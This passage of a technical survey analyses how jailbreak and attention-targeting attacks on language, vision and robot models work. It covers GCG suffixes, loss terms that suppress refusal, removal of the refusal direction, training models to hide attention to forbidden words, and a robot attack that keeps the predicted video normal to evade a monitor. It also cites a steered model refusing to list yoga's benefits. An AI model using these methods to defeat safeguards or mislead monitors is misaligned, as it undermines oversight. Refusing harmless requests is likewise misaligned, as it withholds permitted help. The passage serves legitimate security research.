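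### Blocking the path from the suffix

An attention knockout tests whether attention between two groups of tokens is necessary for an output by setting the attention logits between them to minus infinity. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B and blocked attention to the suffix from one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. When they blocked it from the chat-template tokens just before the answer, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking it from the words of the answer caused only occasional failures.

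The causal mask makes part of this result almost inevitable. The request comes before the suffix, so the suffix cannot change the request's vectors. Only the template tokens come after the suffix when the model generates its first word. If they cannot attend to the suffix, the model computes that word as if the suffix were absent, apart from a small change in token distances. Without the suffix, the model would normally refuse the request.

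The more informative tests control how the answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues forced it to start with spaces, punctuation or the word "Sure", and the knockout still stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. When they supplied a whole affirmative opening, the knockout stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The words of the answer could still attend directly to the suffix, but that was often not enough for the jailbreak to work, so the template tokens do more than produce an agreeable first word.

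A knockout removes a token's content along with its attention weight. The result shows that the attack depends on information from the suffix, but not that it depends on the suffix receiving an unusually large share of attention. A knockout also raises the weights on the remaining tokens. If a suffix held 75% of a head's attention, removing it would multiply the attention on everything else by four, including the harmful request. The attack could therefore fail because the suffix's content is missing or because the request has regained its influence.

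Ben-Tov and colleagues also shrank the largest contributions from the user's message to the template tokens after the softmax. This does not raise the other attention weights, yet it still stopped many GCG attacks. A larger weight on the request is therefore not needed to explain why the attacks failed.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies jailbreaks where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, sets out controls that make a knockout easier to interpret. Running the knockout code with no tokens to block must leave the output exactly the same. Blocking attention to the prompt must change the output, to show that the intervention can affect behaviour. The study also measures how much attention each token normally receives, so that the knockout can be compared with a control that removes a similar amount. Otherwise, a knockout might matter only because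 it removed a lot of attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared several groups of tokens but did not match them by the attention they received.

The model predicts the first word after a prewritten opening from the state of the opening's last token, so blocking later tokens from attending to the opening can't change that word. Such a test shows only whether the opening helps to sustain the jailbreak, not whether the opening starts it.

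Li and colleagues weakened their image attack by adding attention back to the prefix, and concluded that suppressing this attention is "causally necessary". But the result shows only that a large increase in attention on the prefix can stop the attack. The same increase might also stop an attack that never reduced that attention, such as VAE-JB. Since VAE-JB succeeds without the reduction, the reduction is not necessary for jailbreaks in general.

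### The dominance score

To measure what the template tokens take from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues weight attention by the vectors it reads. Let f(x) again be a token's transformed value vector, and y the total output of one layer's attention at the last template token n. The dominance score of a group of tokens T is

$$D_T = \frac{\Big\langle \sum_{j \in T}\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{nj}\, f^{h}(x_j),\; y \Big\rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

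The numerator measures how far the group's contribution extends in the direction of the total, y. If y has length 10 and the suffix contributes a vector that extends 9 units in that direction, the suffix scores 0.9. The scores of all tokens sum to 1, but a single group can score above 1 if other contributions point in the opposite direction. An attention sink scores close to zero.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the others, and the harmful request's score fell. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7 and the suffix dominated from about layer 15.

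This score has a rank correlation of 0.55 with how widely a suffix works, based on 350 suffixes (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer gave a correlation of 0.62 across 100 suffixes (interval 0.46 to 0.74). Squaring 0.55 gives about 0.3, so differences in dominance account for less than a third of the variation in the suffixes' ranks.

This is better correlational evidence than the fall in attention on harmful requests, because the study's design makes reverse causation less likely. The researchers measured dominance before the model wrote anything, so a compliant answer could not have produced it. The relationship also held when they used only prompts that the model had refused. However, some other property of a suffix might make it both dominant and effective against refusal across many prompts, without the dominance causing the effect.

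A measure using only the largest attention weights from the template tokens to the suffix gave a similar pattern. Much of the pattern in the dominance score therefore comes from the attention weights, even though the score also includes the value vectors.

### Patching attention outputs into failed attacks

To test whether the supposed cause is sufficient, researchers must add it to an attack that would otherwise fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They ran each failed prompt but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful prompt. This restored the jailbreak in most cases. Extending the replacement to the first few words of the answer restored it in somewhat more cases.

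The template tokens are identical in both prompts and get information about the rest of the input only through attention. Replacing all their attention outputs with those from the successful run therefore gives them the same states as in that run, so the model's first word must also be the same. The experiment found that the jailbreak usually continues even after that word, although later words can attend to the failed suffix and not to the successful one. The states of a few template tokens are therefore enough for most jailbreaks to succeed.

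This doesn't show that the attention weights alone are enough to change the output. The patch copies the information the template tokens receive through attention, as well as the effect of where they attend. It also includes contributions from the request and the system's own tokens. To test the weights alone, researchers could increase the template tokens' attention to a failed suffix without changing the suffix itself. If the content of the suffix matters, this should rarely produce a jailbreak.

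Attacks that reward attention offer indirect evidence that the shift in attention causes the change in output. GCG-Hij, which adds such a reward to GCG, produced suffixes that worked on more requests, so attention is at least a useful target for the search. But the search changed attention by choosing different tokens, which also had different value vectors, and these may have contributed to the improvement. Srivastava and Panda found that removing the heads that attend most to the system prompt rarely overturns a refusal, so the content of the attacker's tokens may be essential.

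### Successful prefixes with little attention

If high attention on adversarial tokens were the general cause of jailbreaks, it should appear wherever the attacker puts those tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG with the tokens either before or after the request, and tested both versions on 100 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Optimised and tested as a prefix | Optimised and tested as a suffix |
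|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Prefixes worked about as well as suffixes on three of the models, better on Qwen2.5 and worse on Mistral, but the attention patterns differed. Eddoubi and colleagues measured the average attention weight from the words of the target answer to the adversarial tokens and to the request. For successful suffixes, the adversarial tokens received more attention in the later layers, as earlier studies had found. For successful prefixes, the request received more attention than the adversarial tokens in most layers. The prefix received little attention in the later layers and more in the early ones.

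The causal mask may explain this. A prefix comes before the request, so the request's tokens can attend to it and take in information from it. The prefix can then influence the answer indirectly, when the answer attends to the altered request. A suffix cannot influence the answer this way, because the request's tokens cannot attend to anything after them. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention only from the target answer, so they would have missed a shift in the request's attention to the prefix. Their result rules out using high attention from the answer to identify the tokens responsible for the jailbreak, but it doesn't rule out attention as the mechanism.

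The same tokens can also work from more than one position. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 24% of requests when tested on Vicuna in their original position, after the request. The rate rose to 73% when an attack counted as successful if it worked either there or before the request. A second attempt would raise the rate somewhat in any case, but the 49-point increase means that for nearly half the requests, the attack worked only when the tokens came first.

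### Changing the attention logits directly

The cleanest way to test whether attention weights affect the output is to edit the attention logits without changing the input. Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, did this with Alpamayo-R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for a car. In each scene, they added a constant of up to 4 to the logits of the image tokens that covered a vehicle ahead. Adding 4 multiplies a token's weight relative to unedited tokens by about 55, so a vehicle that received 1% of a head's attention would receive 36%.

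The model generates its path from random noise, so two runs on the same scene can differ widely. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues therefore used the same random seed when comparing runs with and without the added constant. Repeating a run with the same seed gave an identical path, so any difference came from the change in attention. In three scenes with five seeds each, the strongest setting moved the path by 0.107 m on average. Changing only the seed moved it by 3.23 m, about 30 times as far.

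A change in attention can alter the output, but a large change can have a small effect. Across 50 scenes, the average displacement of the path grew steadily with the constant, reaching about 0.17 m at the strongest setting. These tests changed only the last eight of the model's 36 layers. In a test on five scenes, changing the first eight layers moved the path by 0.02 m, the last eight by 0.167 m and all 36 by 0.676 m. With all layers changed, the average displacement was still below the variation between seeds, but the largest sideways shift along the path averaged about 2 m, which could matter on a road.

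The experiment is weaker evidence about attacks than these numbers might suggest. The researchers raised attention on a vehicle without trying to cause a particular error, while an attacker would search for the most damaging change. They also had no control that raised attention on an equal number of background tokens, so the path may have changed because attention was disturbed, not because it was raised on the vehicle. The model's written reasoning stayed the same because the edit never reached the steps that produced it, so its stability isn't evidence of robustness.

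### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had argued about how to interpret attention weights before most of these attacks existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether a model's attention weights explain its predictions. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and pass information from word to word. A single attention layer then combined the resulting states into a prediction.

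Jain and Wallace kept those states fixed and searched for new attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. In simplified form, they solved

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of attention weights and cannot exceed about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the predicted probabilities, which the search limited to ε = 0.01 for text classification. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was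 positive. Randomly shuffling the weights in that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

The recurrent layer helps to explain this, because the state at "was" also contains information about nearby words. A model can therefore use information about "waste" without attending to that word. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with one that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with other measures of importance. On film reviews from IMDb, its rank correlation with a gradient-based measure rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention also mattered more when a few words determined the answer. For example, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction on hospital records of patients with diabetes.

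Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same prediction. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

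Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. They succeeded, but the attention usually could not move as far without changing the predictions. On IMDb, one such model's attention differed from the original's by a JSD of 0.405, while its predictions differed by 0.014 on average and its accuracy was unaffected. They then gave the different sets of attention weights to a simple model that processed each word without context. The table shows this model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

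| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the alternatives did on three of the four datasets, so they contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accepted that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, and warned against treating attention as the one true explanation.

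Later work questioned how widely the reply applies. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring the new model to repeat the original's mistakes severely limits the search for different attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the training method produced different attention weights only for classification, and failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

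Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they used. They chose a set of forbidden words I and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in a dataset where gender helped to predict the answer. The penalty cut a BiLSTM's attention on gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained without those words reached only 93.3%, so the BiLSTM was apparently still using gender. The concealment failed in a simpler model without recurrence that had to judge film reviews while barely attending to them. Its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing.

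Pruthi and colleagues found that the recurrent models passed the forbidden information to neighbouring words. When the researchers blocked this route, models tended to enlarge the forbidden words' vectors to make up for their small weights.

None of these three studies tested attacks that change the input. Jain and Wallace edited the attention weights directly, and the other two teams retrained the model. An attacker who cannot alter the model can do neither. Jain and Wallace's result still matters for interpreting attacks, because it shows that a dramatic change in an attention map need not change the output. It does not show that attention is irrelevant, because they could choose the weights freely in models with one attention layer, while an attack on a transformer affects many layers and changes the values as well as the weights.

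The mechanisms that Pruthi and colleagues describe are more directly relevant. An attacker can also shape a patch's value vectors, or place tokens so that their influence passes through other tokens, as may happen with jailbreak prefixes. Low attention on a suspicious token therefore doesn't guarantee that the token is harmless.

Jain and Wallace's method of changing the attention weights while holding everything else fixed could partly settle the question for image attacks. A clean image and its attacked version have the same number of tokens in the same positions, so researchers could run the model on the clean image with the attention weights from the attacked one. If the output changed as it does under the attack, the shift in attention would be sufficient to cause that change. Running the model on the attacked image with the clean image's attention weights would test whether the shift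 is necessary.

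## The trade-off between steering attention and keeping the output usable

An attack that shifts attention too far can make the output useless to the attacker. If a jailbreak draws nearly all the attention to a meaningless suffix, the model may stop refusing but also attend too little to the request to give a relevant reply. Most attention-targeting attacks on text-generating models therefore include a second term in the loss that rewards the desired output.

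### One loss with two terms

The usual form is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{out}} + w\,L_{\text{att}}$$

Here L_out is the output-likelihood loss, and L_att falls as attention moves where the attacker wants it. The weight w sets how much the output loss can rise for each unit drop in the attention loss. With w = 2, the search accepts a change that raises the output loss by 0.1 if it lowers the attention loss by more than 0.05.

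The two terms conflict when a change that lowers one raises the other. Write g_out and g_att for the gradients of the two losses, θ for the angle between them, and ρ = w‖g_att‖/‖g_out‖ for their relative size after weighting. A small step of size η against the combined gradient changes the losses by

$$\Delta L_{\text{out}} \approx -\eta\,\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2\,(1 + \rho\cos\theta), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{att}} \approx -\eta\,\|g_{\text{out}}\|\,\|g_{\text{att}}\|\,(\rho + \cos\theta)$$

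If the cosine is negative, both losses fall only when ρ lies between |cos θ| and 1/|cos θ|. At a cosine of −0.5, that range runs from 0.5 to 2, so many weights lower both losses. At −0.9, it runs only from 0.9 to 1.1, so almost any weight lowers one loss and raises the other. These formulas are approximate for real attacks, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component and GCG replaces whole tokens.

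Li and colleagues measured this cosine in their image jailbreak, Seeing No Evil, and counted values below −0.5 as severe conflicts. They blame such conflicts for the slow progress of attacks that use only an output loss, but those attacks have no second gradient to oppose the first. The output gradient also passes through the attention weights, so it already includes any effect that attention on the prefix has on the target text. Their attack still needed 40% fewer iterations, so the attention terms helped the search, though perhaps for another reason.

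### Reducing the conflict

An attacker can remove the conflicting part of a gradient before adding the two together. When the gradients point in opposing directions, the corrected attention gradient is

$$g'_{\text{att}} = g_{\text{att}} - \frac{g_{\text{att}} \cdot g_{\text{out}}}{\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{out}}$$

The remaining part of the attention gradient is perpendicular to the output gradient, so a small step lowers the output loss as fast as it would without an attention term. Patch-Fool needed this correction because simply adding its two losses weakened the attack.

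Tae and Lee found a similar effect in DRIFT, their attack on robots, although none of its loss terms involves attention. When the loss covered all ten denoising steps, the gradients from different steps partly cancelled, and the attack succeeded 14.9% of the time. PCGrad, which removes the opposing components, raised the success rate to 30.9%, and restored it to 100% when the loss covered fewer steps.

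Other attacks change when or how strongly the attention term acts. In Attention Hijacking, Wang and colleagues stop penalising a head once it reaches the required ratio, which leaves the output loss to guide the rest of the search. Pandya and colleagues minimise the attention loss first and the output loss afterwards, so they don't need to weight one against the other. The second phase can undo some of the shift in attention if that makes the target more likely.

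Silva and colleagues reset the loss weights at every step so that the weighted attention and embedding losses are equal. In effect, a 1% change in either loss counts the same. This keeps a loss with large values from dominating, but it doesn't help when the two losses' gradients point in opposite directions.

### Three meanings of fidelity

Studies of these attacks use "fidelity" and similar words for three different properties. One is that the perturbation, whether pixel changes or added tokens, stays small. A tighter limit leaves less room to satisfy both losses. With noise of up to 8/255, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 45.7% for standard methods.

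The output should also stay coherent and on task. For a jailbreak, this means the reply makes sense and fulfills the request. The output-likelihood loss encourages this only indirectly, since it usually covers just a short opening of the reply.

The third is that the output reaches the attacker's target, such as a fixed sentence, a wrong label or a particular robot movement. Such an output can still be off task. Attention Hijacking makes a model answer harmless questions with a fixed refusal, which is fluent and what the attacker wanted but useless to the user. A jailbroken model can also produce the target opening and then refuse, as Wang and colleagues observed with GCG. *Mirage in the Eyes* aims for captions that stay fluent while their content becomes false.

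### Too little attention on the request

In the AttnGCG study, Wang and colleagues argue that a jailbreak needs the model to pay less attention to the harmful request, but not too little. They compared the average attention weight on the request's tokens across several methods. The table also shows each method's success rate on Llama-2-Chat-7B. ICA places an example of a harmful question and a compliant answer in the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves readable role-play prompts.

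| Method | Attention per request token | Success, GPT-4 | Success, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.0771 | 0% | 0% |
| ICA | 0.0536 | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0.0456 | 48% | 51% |
| AttnGCG | 0.0417 | 58% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0119 | 35% | 56% |

AutoDAN left the least attention on the request but succeeded less often than AttnGCG. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that barely attends to the request may write irrelevant content. They keep the output loss in AttnGCG partly to prevent this, since the target opening restates the request and the model needs the request to predict that opening.

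The results from the two judges somewhat support this explanation. AutoDAN's success rate is 21 points higher when measured by refusal phrases than when judged by GPT-4, while the gap for AttnGCG is 2 points. Many of the replies to AutoDAN's prompts therefore avoided the usual refusal phrases but did not fulfill the request. Some of these may have been late refusals or incomplete answers rather than irrelevant ones.

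The attention scores are harder to interpret. AutoDAN's prompts are much longer than a GCG suffix, so their length might explain the low score, and something else about AutoDAN might have caused the poor replies. AutoDAN's prompts also made the best starting points for AttnGCG, so starting with very little attention on the request did not prevent useful replies. A better test would compare relevant and irrelevant replies to prompts of the same length from the same method.

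Changing the weight of the attention term tests the trade-off more directly. The table shows percentage success rates on Gemma-7B, with plain GCG on the left and the weight increasing to the right.

| Judge | No attention term | Lowest weight | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63 | 64 | 68 | 75 | 73 | 72 | 67 |
| Refusal phrases | 90 | 89 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 90 |

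As the weight on attention increases, the success rate judged by GPT-4 rises and then falls, while the rate based on refusal phrases hardly changes. We would expect this if too much weight led to more replies that neither refuse nor answer. However, with 100 requests, the fall from 75% to 67% is little more than one standard error.

### Adding an output term to an attention attack

The loss in the main version of the Attention Redistribution Attack has no output term, so nothing in it keeps the reply on task. Srivastava and Panda print excerpts from three successful attacks, and all three replies address the request, but three chosen examples can't show how common such replies are.

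They also tried a version with only an output loss and one with both an output loss and an attention loss. The table compares these with the three-layer attention attack on the same ten requests. Each cell gives the average fall in attention to the system prompt and the number of refusals overturned.

| Model | Attention only, 5 tokens | Output only, 5 tokens | Both, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
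| Llama-3-8B | 63.2%, 3 of 10 | 16.5%, 0 of 10 | 43.9%, 0 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.5%, 4 of 10 | 42.3%, 4 of 10 | 50.8%, 4 of 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0%, 0 of 10 | 43.8%, 0 of 10 | 50.3%, 0 of 10 |

On Llama-3-8B, the combined version reduced attention less than the attention-only version did and overturned no refusals. The two losses may conflict, but the versions differed in more than the output loss. The combined version used twice as many tokens, which should have made it easier to draw attention away. Its published description also does not say which heads its attention loss covers. If it covered all of them, the closest match is the all-heads version, which also used ten tokens and reduced attention by only 26.9%. Adding the output loss would then have coincided with a larger reduction on Llama-3-8B but smaller ones on the other two models.

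Srivastava and Panda conclude that optimising only the output "underperforms attention-based variants on every model". This is true of the fall in attention, but not of the success rate. On Mistral-7B, the output-only version overturned as many refusals as the three-layer version while reducing attention about half as much. On Gemma-2-9B, neither overturned any. The output-only version has a lower success rate on every model only when compared with the best attention-only version for that model, and on Mistral-7B the difference is one request.

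Ten requests are too few to settle any of this. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would fail on all ten about one time in nine. If two versions were equally good and had three successes between them, all three would come from the same version about one time in five. The tie on Mistral-7B is just as uncertain, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 43 percentage points either way. Running all three versions on the 200 requests of the main test would have cut the margin to about 10 points.

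### When a change to the queries leaves attention unchanged

The same tension appears when developers steer a model for ordinary purposes. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal states while it runs, for example to make its answers more truthful. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering the queries, which affects a head only by changing its attention weights, so the side effects are easier to trace.

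Suppose that steering adds λr to a query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength. The logit for token j rises by λ r·k_j/√d, where k_j is the token's key and d the key dimension. The ratio between the attention weights of any two tokens j and m becomes

$$\frac{\alpha'_j}{\alpha'_m} = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_m}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot(k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Attention therefore stays the same only if r·(k_j − k_m) = 0 for every pair of tokens. Equivalently, r must be orthogonal to every key's deviation from the average key:

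$$r \cdot (k_j - \bar{k}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } j$$

Suppose three tokens have keys (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 5). Adding (1, 0) to the query raises all three logits equally, so the attention weights after softmax don't change. Adding (0, 1) raises the logits in proportion to 0, 2 and 5, which moves attention towards the third token.

If the keys in a context vary in all d directions, only r = 0 satisfies the condition. In practice, most of the variation lies in a few directions, so a steering vector can come close to satisfying it. But a query affects a head's output only through attention, so preserving attention exactly also removes the steering. Luo and colleagues found that even partly preserving attention, by removing the directions that accounted for 20% of the variance in the keys, eliminated most of the steering effect.

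### Protecting the tokens that matter

Luo and colleagues therefore protect only the attention the model needs for other tasks. For each head, they find the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, these sets usually had fewer than 30 tokens. Their method, SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that most strongly shift attention between these important tokens and the rest. It still allows attention to shift within each of these two groups, and changes the steering vector only in the 20% of heads most prone to harmful shifts.

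The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. TruthfulQA measures the intended effect of steering towards truthful answers. The other four rows measure unrelated abilities, averaged over steering towards four different behaviours.

| Test | No steering | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
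| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |

Ordinary steering more than halved the average score on the unrelated tests, from 59.6 to 26.6, while SKOP kept it at 55.5. The errors resemble the irrelevant replies in the AttnGCG study. One mathematics problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, but a model steered towards seeking power replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. False claims of missing information appeared in 11 of 100 answers under ordinary steering and in one under SKOP.

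SKOP does more than weaken the steering. Luo and colleagues split the steering vector in the most affected heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. The kept part raised the TruthfulQA score to 53.5 and left the average on two unrelated tests at 66.9. When scaled to the same length, the removed part raised TruthfulQA to 52.3 but cut the average on the unrelated tests to 28.2. Most of the damage therefore came from particular shifts in attention that were largely unnecessary for the intended behaviour.

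Long inputs were harder to protect. With 16,000 tokens of context, the unsteered model retrieved a hidden fact 97.8% of the time. Steering it towards a particular format reduced this to 72.6% without SKOP and 88.2% with it. This test covered one model and one formatting instruction.

The condition on queries does not carry over directly to attacks, because an altered input also changes keys and values. But the same distinction between useful and harmful shifts may still apply. In Li and colleagues' image jailbreak, attention to the prefix dropped far more than attention to the user's question. That may help explain how the attack could weaken refusals without making the model lose track of the question.

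### Keeping a robot's predicted future normal

A recent attack on robots puts output fidelity into the loss explicitly. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerTrace*, attacked world action models, which predict both a robot's next movements and a short video of what will happen. A person or a monitoring program could inspect the video before the robot moves. The attacker therefore wants the robot to move towards a chosen action a* while the predicted video stays normal:

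$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(a_h(x+\delta) - a^*\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\hat z(x+\delta) - \hat z(x)\big\|^2$$

Here a_h is the attacked part of the movement at step h, ẑ is the predicted video in the model's internal representation, and λ weights the second term. The noise δ is the same for every camera frame and task, and no pixel changes by more than 4/255. The attack includes all three kinds of fidelity, as a limit on the noise, a term that keeps the video normal, and a term that moves the robot towards the target. The loss contains no attention term, so the attack does not target attention.

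The table shows how much keeping the video normal weakens the attack on LIBERO, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The shift is the action's average movement towards the target, as a percentage of half the action's range. The video change is relative to the clean prediction, and random noise of the same size is the baseline.

| Model | Shift, target term only | Shift, both terms | Video change, target term only | Video change, both terms | Video change, random noise |
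|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM-Joint | 67.3 | 54.2 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Faster-WAM | 76.5 | 72.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VA | 19.1 | 11.9 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The second term weakened the attacker's control by very different amounts. FastWAM-Joint and Faster-WAM still failed at least 99% of tasks, and their predicted videos changed less than under random noise. On RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks, the shift in FastWAM-Joint fell by almost half, from 29.3 to 15.6. The attacker lost no control over one version of OpenWAM, but that model's video remained far from normal.

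Dai and colleagues then ran FastWAM-Joint's predicted movements in the simulator from 200 starting positions. With both terms in the loss, the predicted video looked more like the normal movement than the one the robot actually made in 93% of cases. The robot's hand still ended up an average of 13.3 cm from where it should have been, compared with 27.4 cm when the attack ignored the video.

Keeping the video normal also changed which tokens carried the attack. In FastWAM-Joint, the part that plans movements attends to tokens for both the current camera frame and the predicted future. Dai and colleagues restored the clean keys and values of each group in turn. Without the video term, restoring the future tokens removed 64% of the attack's effect and restoring the current-frame tokens removed 47%. With the video term, the figures were 12% and 99%. Faster-WAM and one OpenWAM model showed a similar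 switch, while LingBot-VA and another OpenWAM model still depended mainly on the future tokens. Because the test restored keys and values together, it shows which tokens carried the attack but not whether the effect came from altered attention weights or altered content.

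## Comparison with other white-box attacks

Attention is only one part of a model that a white-box attacker can exploit. Jain and colleagues sort attacks on multimodal models by the attacker's goal. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 20 try to cause errors, 21 try to defeat safety training, 14 try to control the model's behaviour and 11 corrupt its training, with one study counted twice. Sorting by goal groups together attacks that work in very different ways. Sorting by what the attacker changes and what the loss measures is more useful for comparing how they work.

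### What the attacker changes and what the loss measures

An attacker who changes only pixels or tokens can search for effective changes on a private copy of the model, then send the altered input to someone else's copy. Other attacks change the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token, and can use vectors that match no token in the vocabulary. An attacker needs control of the running model to change the attention weights, the activations (the vectors in the residual stream) or the model's own weights.

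The loss is a separate choice. It can measure the probability of an output, the attention weights, or how far the activations extend in a particular direction, such as one linked to refusal. The table also includes HackAttend, which blocks attention inside the model, and two studies of attention as an explanation, which were not attacks.

| What changes | Output | Attention | Internal direction |
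|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels or tokens | PGD, GCG | Attention-Fool, AttnGCG, GCG-Hij, ASTRA, Attention Hijacking | Token searches that suppress refusal |
| Embeddings | Optimised vectors that match no token | – | – |
| Attention weights | HackAttend | Jain and Wallace's alternative weights | – |
| Activations | – | – | Removal of the refusal direction |
| Model weights | Fine-tuning | Pruthi and colleagues' concealment training | Edit that removes the refusal direction |

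Most attention-targeting attacks belong in the first row. They modify the input, as PGD and GCG do, and usually search in the same way, so the main difference is the loss. An input filter or noise limit therefore constrains both kinds of attack.

### HackAttend changes the attention mask

In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) left the text unchanged and altered the attention mask of BERT-base. Their attack, HackAttend, changes attention directly and uses a loss on the output, which is the reverse of AttnGCG's approach.

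BERT-base computes 144 tables of attention weights for each text. HackAttend ranks the layers and heads by how much masking them harms the prediction. Within a head, it uses the gradient of the classification loss to choose 1% of the entries to mask. Masking sets the weights of those entries to zero and raises the others. If the prediction doesn't change, HackAttend tries the next head.

The table shows how often this overturned a correct prediction, compared with masking random entries in random heads.

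| Task | Accuracy without an attack | HackAttend success | Random masking success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue comprehension (DREAM) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| Logical reasoning (ReClor) | 51.8% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

Random masking worked surprisingly well on the first three tasks. Both methods could try many heads, and the models were probably unsure of many answers they got right. On HellaSwag, for example, accuracy was only 39.6%, while guessing among four options gives 25%. The film reviews are more informative for comparing the two methods, because random masking almost never worked there and using the gradient made a clear difference.

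Liong and colleagues wanted to understand attention, not to propose a practical attack. Anyone who can edit a model's attention mask could usually change its output more directly. They tested only BERT-base, so their success rates don't show how vulnerable large language models are.

### The refusal direction

The main alternative to attention as an internal target comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations x over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

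$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Here H is the set of harmful instructions and B is the set of harmless ones. Each layer and token position gives a different vector, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusal with the fewest side effects.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests of one activation direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. These tests provide evidence that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, while most studies of attention attacks lack evidence of both necessity and sufficiency.

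Attention and the refusal direction are connected, because attention heads can carry the direction from the request to the position where the model begins its answer. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and f(x) is a token's transformed value vector, a head adds this much refusal at position n:

$$o_n \cdot \hat r = \sum_j \alpha_{nj}\, f(x_j)\cdot \hat r$$

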